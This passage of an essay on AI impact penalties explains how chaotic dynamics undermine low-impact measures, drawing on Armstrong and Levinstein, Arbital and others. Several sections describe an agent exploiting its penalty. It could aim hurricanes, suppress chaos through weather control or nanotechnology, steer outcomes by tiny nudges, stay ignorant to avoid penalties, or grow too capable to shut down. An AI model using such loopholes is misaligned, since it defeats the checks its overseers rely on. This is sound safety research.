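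$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss that occurred, $\alpha$ is now the target loss rate and $\eta$ is a step size. With a target of 5% and $\eta = 1$, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.95 and a safe one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 safe actions offset one harmful action. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the target.

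This uses realized outcomes to set the weight, but the penalty still depends on the overseers' scores. If every overseer gave the gamble the same score as doing nothing, its penalty would be 0 at any weight, and no number of bad outcomes would deter the agent. At least one overseer therefore has to score the gamble differently from doing nothing because of its risk.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, found a different limitation in a gridworld with breakable vats. On a board with an empty vat on the shortest path, a penalty based on random auxiliary rewards raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. On a similar board with a person trapped in the vat, an agent without the penalty smashed the vat as a shortcut, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, the agent usually walked around the vat and freed the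 person in only 0.3% of episodes. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, not other people's, and does so only through an extra term in the reward. For example, an agent could lock someone in a room without penalty if none of its auxiliary goals involved that person or room. The objection applies in both deterministic and stochastic environments. The paper proposes first ruling out actions that are unacceptable for the person affected, then letting the agent pursue its own objective.

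## Chaotic worlds, where every small act has large effects

In a deterministic world, inaction leads to only one future, but a designer can do without methods for handling chance only if they know the present state exactly. Many physical systems are chaotic, so small differences between two states grow exponentially. Any uncertainty about the present state then leads to many possible futures, as in a stochastic world.

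### How a fixed rule can look like chance

Suppose a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes the air in a house and everyone in it. At each step the number doubles, and any whole-number part drops off:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4, with no randomness. The values behave like positions on a circle, since a number just below 1 is next to 0.

If two starting states differ by one part in a billion and the difference doubles at each step, they differ by $2^n \times 10^{-9}$ after $n$ steps. Since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion, the difference reaches full size in about 30 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends accurate prediction by only about ten steps, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand.

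Suppose the visitor passes the table at step 40 and breaks the vase if $x$ is then below 0.1. Someone who knows the starting value exactly can predict whether the vase will break. For someone who knows it only to within a billionth, the range of possible values by step 40 stretches about 1,100 times round the circle. A tenth of that range lies below 0.1, so the best forecast is a 10% chance of breakage, as in the stochastic version of the room. Each doubling moves the binary digits of $x$ one place to the left and drops the first. The visitor's behaviour therefore depends on the starting value's digits from the 41st onwards, which act as a random seed because the measurement gives only about the first 30.

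Wainwright and Eckersley make the same point about SafeLife, their grid game. In a chaotic deterministic environment, the inaction state at each time is definite only if the starting state is specified to arbitrary precision. With any uncertainty about the starting state, the inaction state could vary widely, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare distributions instead of single states.

Weather is the usual real example. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess based on the location's historical records. They add that simple chaotic systems often have predictable statistics, like the 10% above. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and then even the odds are hard to forecast.

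### A breath and a broken vase

The same-chance comparison would start two copies of the house from exactly the same $x$, one with the agent acting and one without. If the agent does nothing, the copies stay identical and the deviation is 0.

Suppose instead that the agent's movement shifts $x$ by a billionth. The copies hardly differ for the first 20 steps. By step 40, a movement 0.1% stronger would have put the air in a completely different state. Averaged over movements of slightly different strengths, the copies differ as much as two unrelated runs, so the expected deviation is 0.18, as in the separate-run comparison. Giving each event its own random number would not reduce this deviation, because the movement does cause the stumble.

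Chaos makes the measure less useful as the number of things it tracks grows. Suppose a town has 1,000 fragile objects, each with a 10% chance of breaking through chaotic events, and the deviation is the number of objects whose final state differs from the baseline. If the agent moves at all, 180 objects differ on average. If it also smashes a vase, the average rises to only 180.7, because that vase now differs with probability 0.9 instead of 0.18.

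With the earlier rewards of 50 points for going straight through the vase and 48 for walking round it, the agent prefers the detour to the direct route only if the weight $\lambda$ is above about 2.8, and to standing still only if $\lambda$ is below $48/180$, or about 0.27. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never walks round the vase. It smashes the vase if $\lambda$ is below about 0.28 and stands still if $\lambda$ is higher.

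Steep discounting helps a little. A shift of one part in a billion takes about 30 steps to reach full size, and a shift of one part in a thousand takes about 10. If the deviation counts as 0 until then and as its full value afterwards, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the smaller act 4% of the maximum penalty and the larger act 35%. A factor of 0.99 gives them 74% and 90%, which are much harder to tell apart. A penalty that covers distant effects therefore also counts the large deviations that chaos produces from small acts.

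Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, finds the same fault in measures based on physics. Counting the particles an act affects fails even without chaos, because the gravity of a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared. Adding up how far an act is expected to move every atom avoids this problem. But if the universe contains even one sufficiently chaotic process, any sneeze gets a very high score, and the measure no longer distinguishes dangerous acts from harmless ones.

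Arbital describes how an agent under such a penalty might deliberately aim a hurricane or a lightning strike, since this adds nothing to the penalty if its every act changes the weather anyway. The penalty could also seem to work at first, because an AI in training might have a crude model of the world, with few links between its actions and distant events. As the model improved, every action would reach the maximum penalty, possibly after the AI had become too capable for anyone to shut it down.

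An agent that has to act also has a reason to suppress the chaos. Guarding the vase lowers its penalty from 0.18 to 0.1, as it did when the designer compared separate runs. Arbital gives a larger-scale example, in which an AI sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions will not disturb the weather. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* expected that, under coarse-grained measures, an AI would end up using nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and keep the world on the path it would have taken without the AI.

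### The breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that some of these large effects should not count at all. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a fickle voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and the election is so close that Alice wins as a result. They say the AI's impact should still count as low, since all sorts of minor events could have changed the result of an election that close.

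They answer this by counting only the changes that one could predict in advance. If $A$ is "Alice wins" and $X$ is, as before, the AI being switched on, the foreseeable impact is the difference between $P(A \mid X)$ and $P(A \mid \neg X)$. An AI with no idea how breakfast affects the vote puts Alice's chances at 50% either way, so the foreseeable impact is 0, even though switching it on turned out to change the winner.

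*The mathematics of reduced impact* explains why an impact measure must estimate each probability with and without the AI before subtracting. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 20 coasts, and the AI's activity affects which one in a way nobody can predict. Each coast has a 5% chance of being hit with or without the AI, so every difference is 0. Estimating the probability that the AI changes where the hurricane lands would instead give 95%.

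This method works well in the town with 1,000 fragile objects. Moving about leaves every object's chance of breaking at 10%, so it has no penalty. Smashing the vase has a penalty of 0.9, so the agent walks round it if the penalty's weight is above about 2.2.

Armstrong and Levinstein also expect the AI's own limits to help. An AI that has trouble predicting an outcome will tend to give it similar probabilities with and without its activity, which separates inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. They claim that an action's impact is certainly low if a chaotic process absorbs the whole difference it makes. This seems too strong, because Bob lost an election he would have won. They can defend the weaker claim that the AI did not aim at that result and could not have avoided such effects by being careful.

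### Impact depends on who is predicting

The same breakfast can have very different scores depending on what the agent can foresee. Suppose the agent thinks that apricots raise this voter's chance of choosing Alice by ten percentage points, and that there is a one in a thousand chance that the other voters are exactly tied. The foreseeable impact is $0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$. If the agent knows that the others are tied, the impact is 0.1. If it can also predict with certainty that biscuits would mean a vote for Bob and apricots a vote for Alice, the impact is 1.

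Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* point out that an agent that can predict a chaotic system can also steer it with tiny nudges. In the doubling world, an agent that knows $x$ to one part in $10^{15}$ can forecast its value at step 40 to within about 0.001. It can then make the visitor stumble by nudging $x$ by less than one part in a trillion, and it foresees an impact of 1. An agent that knows $x$ only to a billionth would still put the chance of a stumble at 10% after the same nudge, so its foreseeable impact is 0. These results seem right, because only the first agent is choosing whether the visitor stumbles.

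But the penalty has to use everything the agent knows. To keep ordinary actions from reaching the maximum penalty, a designer might compute it with a simpler model that can't predict how small actions affect the weather. An agent planning with a better model could then use small actions to bring about whatever outcome it was aiming for, without penalty.

Chaos limits an agent's ability to plan large effects from small acts. Heninger and Johnson argue that some measurement error always remains, so no intelligence can make certain predictions. In some stories, an AI confined to a box changes someone's tone of voice and so sets off a chain of events that kills everybody. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some step unpredictable. It also says that chaos among neurons typically develops in less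 than a second, so some human behavior, perhaps including a capricious vote, may be predictable only as probabilities. To control the weather, an agent would have to make new adjustments every day, and each would have foreseeable effects that the penalty could include.

Naiff and Goel raise a broader worry about defining impact in terms of a model that changes. As the AI learns more, what it counts as a large impact may diverge from what people count as one. They point out that this happens to people too, as when someone who loses their religious faith stops thinking that private blasphemy has enormous consequences.

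### Upheaval with unpredictable results

Counting only foreseeable changes creates a loophole. It might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt, a concern raised on Arbital. Suppose the poison will kill ten of a town's 10,000 residents at random. Each resident's chance of survival falls by 0.001, so a measure that takes the largest change for any one resident gives a penalty of only 0.001. If the designer makes the measure also track total deaths from poisoning, the AI can foresee that the total will rise from 0 to 10, even though it can't predict who will die. Comparing the distributions of that total with and without the release then gives a penalty of 1.

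Measuring totals doesn't help if a major disruption doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning a two-candidate election, and an agent burns the ballots and picks the winner by tossing a coin. Her chance is still 50%, so the foreseeable impact on who wins is 0, whether the designer compares distributions or expected values. To detect the act, the designer would have to list something like "officials counted the ballots", which requires thinking of ballots beforehand.

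The loophole also gives an agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the number of bees in a valley is equally likely to rise or fall next year. The agent's task involves spraying one of two chemicals, one that would make the number certain to rise and one that would make it certain to fall, and the agent doesn't know which is in the tank. If it doesn't test the chemical, it estimates the chance of a rise at 0.5 whether or not it sprays, so the penalty for spraying is 0. If it tests the chemical first, it knows that spraying would change the chance to 0 or 1, and the penalty for spraying is 0.5 either way.

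This is an instance of a general inequality. For any information $I$ that the AI's activity does not alter,

$$\left|P(A \mid X) - P(A \mid \neg X)\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_I\left|P(A \mid X, I) - P(A \mid \neg X, I)\right|.$$

The right-hand side is the average foreseeable impact after learning $I$. If the agent keeps the same plan, learning more can therefore raise its expected penalty but never lower it. A designer could base the penalty on what the agent would have known after reasonable checks, but somebody would then have to decide which checks are reasonable.

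### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel

Naiff and Goel note that moral philosophy faces a similar problem, and cite Hilary Greaves's work on "cluelessness". Lifting a finger may affect the weather and eventually delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and the future takes another course. These unintended consequences could be far larger than the intended ones, so it can seem that nobody ever knows which of two acts would turn out better.

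A common answer is that unforeseeable consequences cancel in expectation. The child conceived a few seconds later might become a tyrant, but so might the child who would otherwise have been conceived. If each has probability $p$ of causing harm $H$, the expected difference in harm is $pH - pH = 0$, so one can decide by the foreseeable consequences alone.

The cancellation requires equal probabilities. This is easy to accept for lifting a finger, since there is no reason to think that doing so makes tyrants more likely. It is harder to accept for a new railway, because there are particular reasons to expect lasting benefits and particular reasons to expect lasting harms, and being unable to weigh these reasons does not show that they balance.

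The same reasoning supports ignoring a breath's effects on next year's hurricanes, and it seems sound there because the breath only exchanges one hurricane season for another with the same odds. The comparison fails for the burnt ballots. Someone choosing between acts by their expected value wants the possible gains and losses to cancel, because what remains shows which act is better. But a designer uses an impact penalty because the agent's estimates of good and bad may be wrong, so the agent's estimate that abolishing an election causes no expected loss would do little to reassure the designer.

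### Whether the designer must teach human values anyway

Sceptics on AI alignment forums have used chaos to argue that impact measures save no work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any computer that does something important warms the air around it, alters the weather and changes when people meet, so different children are eventually born.
2. A useful measure must therefore ignore most differences between the world with the AI and the world without it.
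3. Which differences it should keep depends on what people care about.
4. Teaching this to an AI takes about as much work as teaching it human values, and an AI that had learned human values would not need an impact penalty.

Yudkowsky disputes the third step. He suggests that a much simpler quantity, roughly the impact on every process worth modelling on a large scale, might be an upper limit on the impact on everything people value. He thinks aliens with quite different minds could devise a measure that we would also regard as safe. This is a reason for hope, but he doesn't specify the quantity. Focusing on large-scale processes wouldn't be enough either, because hurricanes are both large and chaotic, and the measure would still have to compare their odds.

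The fourth step looks weaker. Knowing which variables matter takes much less information than knowing which of their values are good. A list of 20 yes-or-no variables takes a few lines to write, but the variables have about a million combinations, and a full account of human values would have to rank them all.

Naiff and Goel accept that measuring impact requires some knowledge of what people care about, but give several reasons why impact should be easier to learn than values. The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts. For larger ones, it only has to steer the agent back toward small impacts. Overestimating an impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. And people who disagree about values may agree about impact, as Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. When people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as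 impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This rule works less well for eight billion people than for two, because almost any act matters a great deal to at least one person in eight billion.

According to Arbital, consequences the designer wants are harder to handle. If an AI cures cancer, hospital incomes fall and the population rises, and nobody wants the AI to prevent either. But if the cure replicates and consumes the biosphere, that is also a consequence of the cure. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones seems to require a value judgement, which would lose the simplicity that made low impact attractive. Even so, Arbital suggests, an impact measure could list a plan's largest effects so that the AI's operators could ask about each one.

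Defenders of attainable utility reply that a measure should track what the agent can achieve, not how the world is arranged. In the doubling world, an agent that doesn't know the later digits of $x$ expects the goal of putting flowers in the vase to be worth 0.9 whether or not it breathes. Breathing changes the details of what happens later but not this value, so it has no penalty. Smashing the vase lowers the value to 0, so it is penalized.

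This depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Suppose a goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every detailed arrangement of the air and the furniture. If smashing the vase replaces a million equally likely arrangements with a million others, and the agent can't influence which one occurs, the expected reward changes by only about 0.0003 on average. An error of 1% in the agent's estimates would be much larger than that change. The goals therefore have to concern broad features of the world. The success of random pixel weights on SafeLife's levels with spawners suggests that these need not be features anyone values.

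A designer could also use a single auxiliary goal, such as staying switched on. Breathing wouldn't change the agent's chance of staying on, so the penalty for disabling the off switch would still stand out in a chaotic world. But smashing the vase wouldn't change that chance either, so the designer would have to protect the vase some other way.
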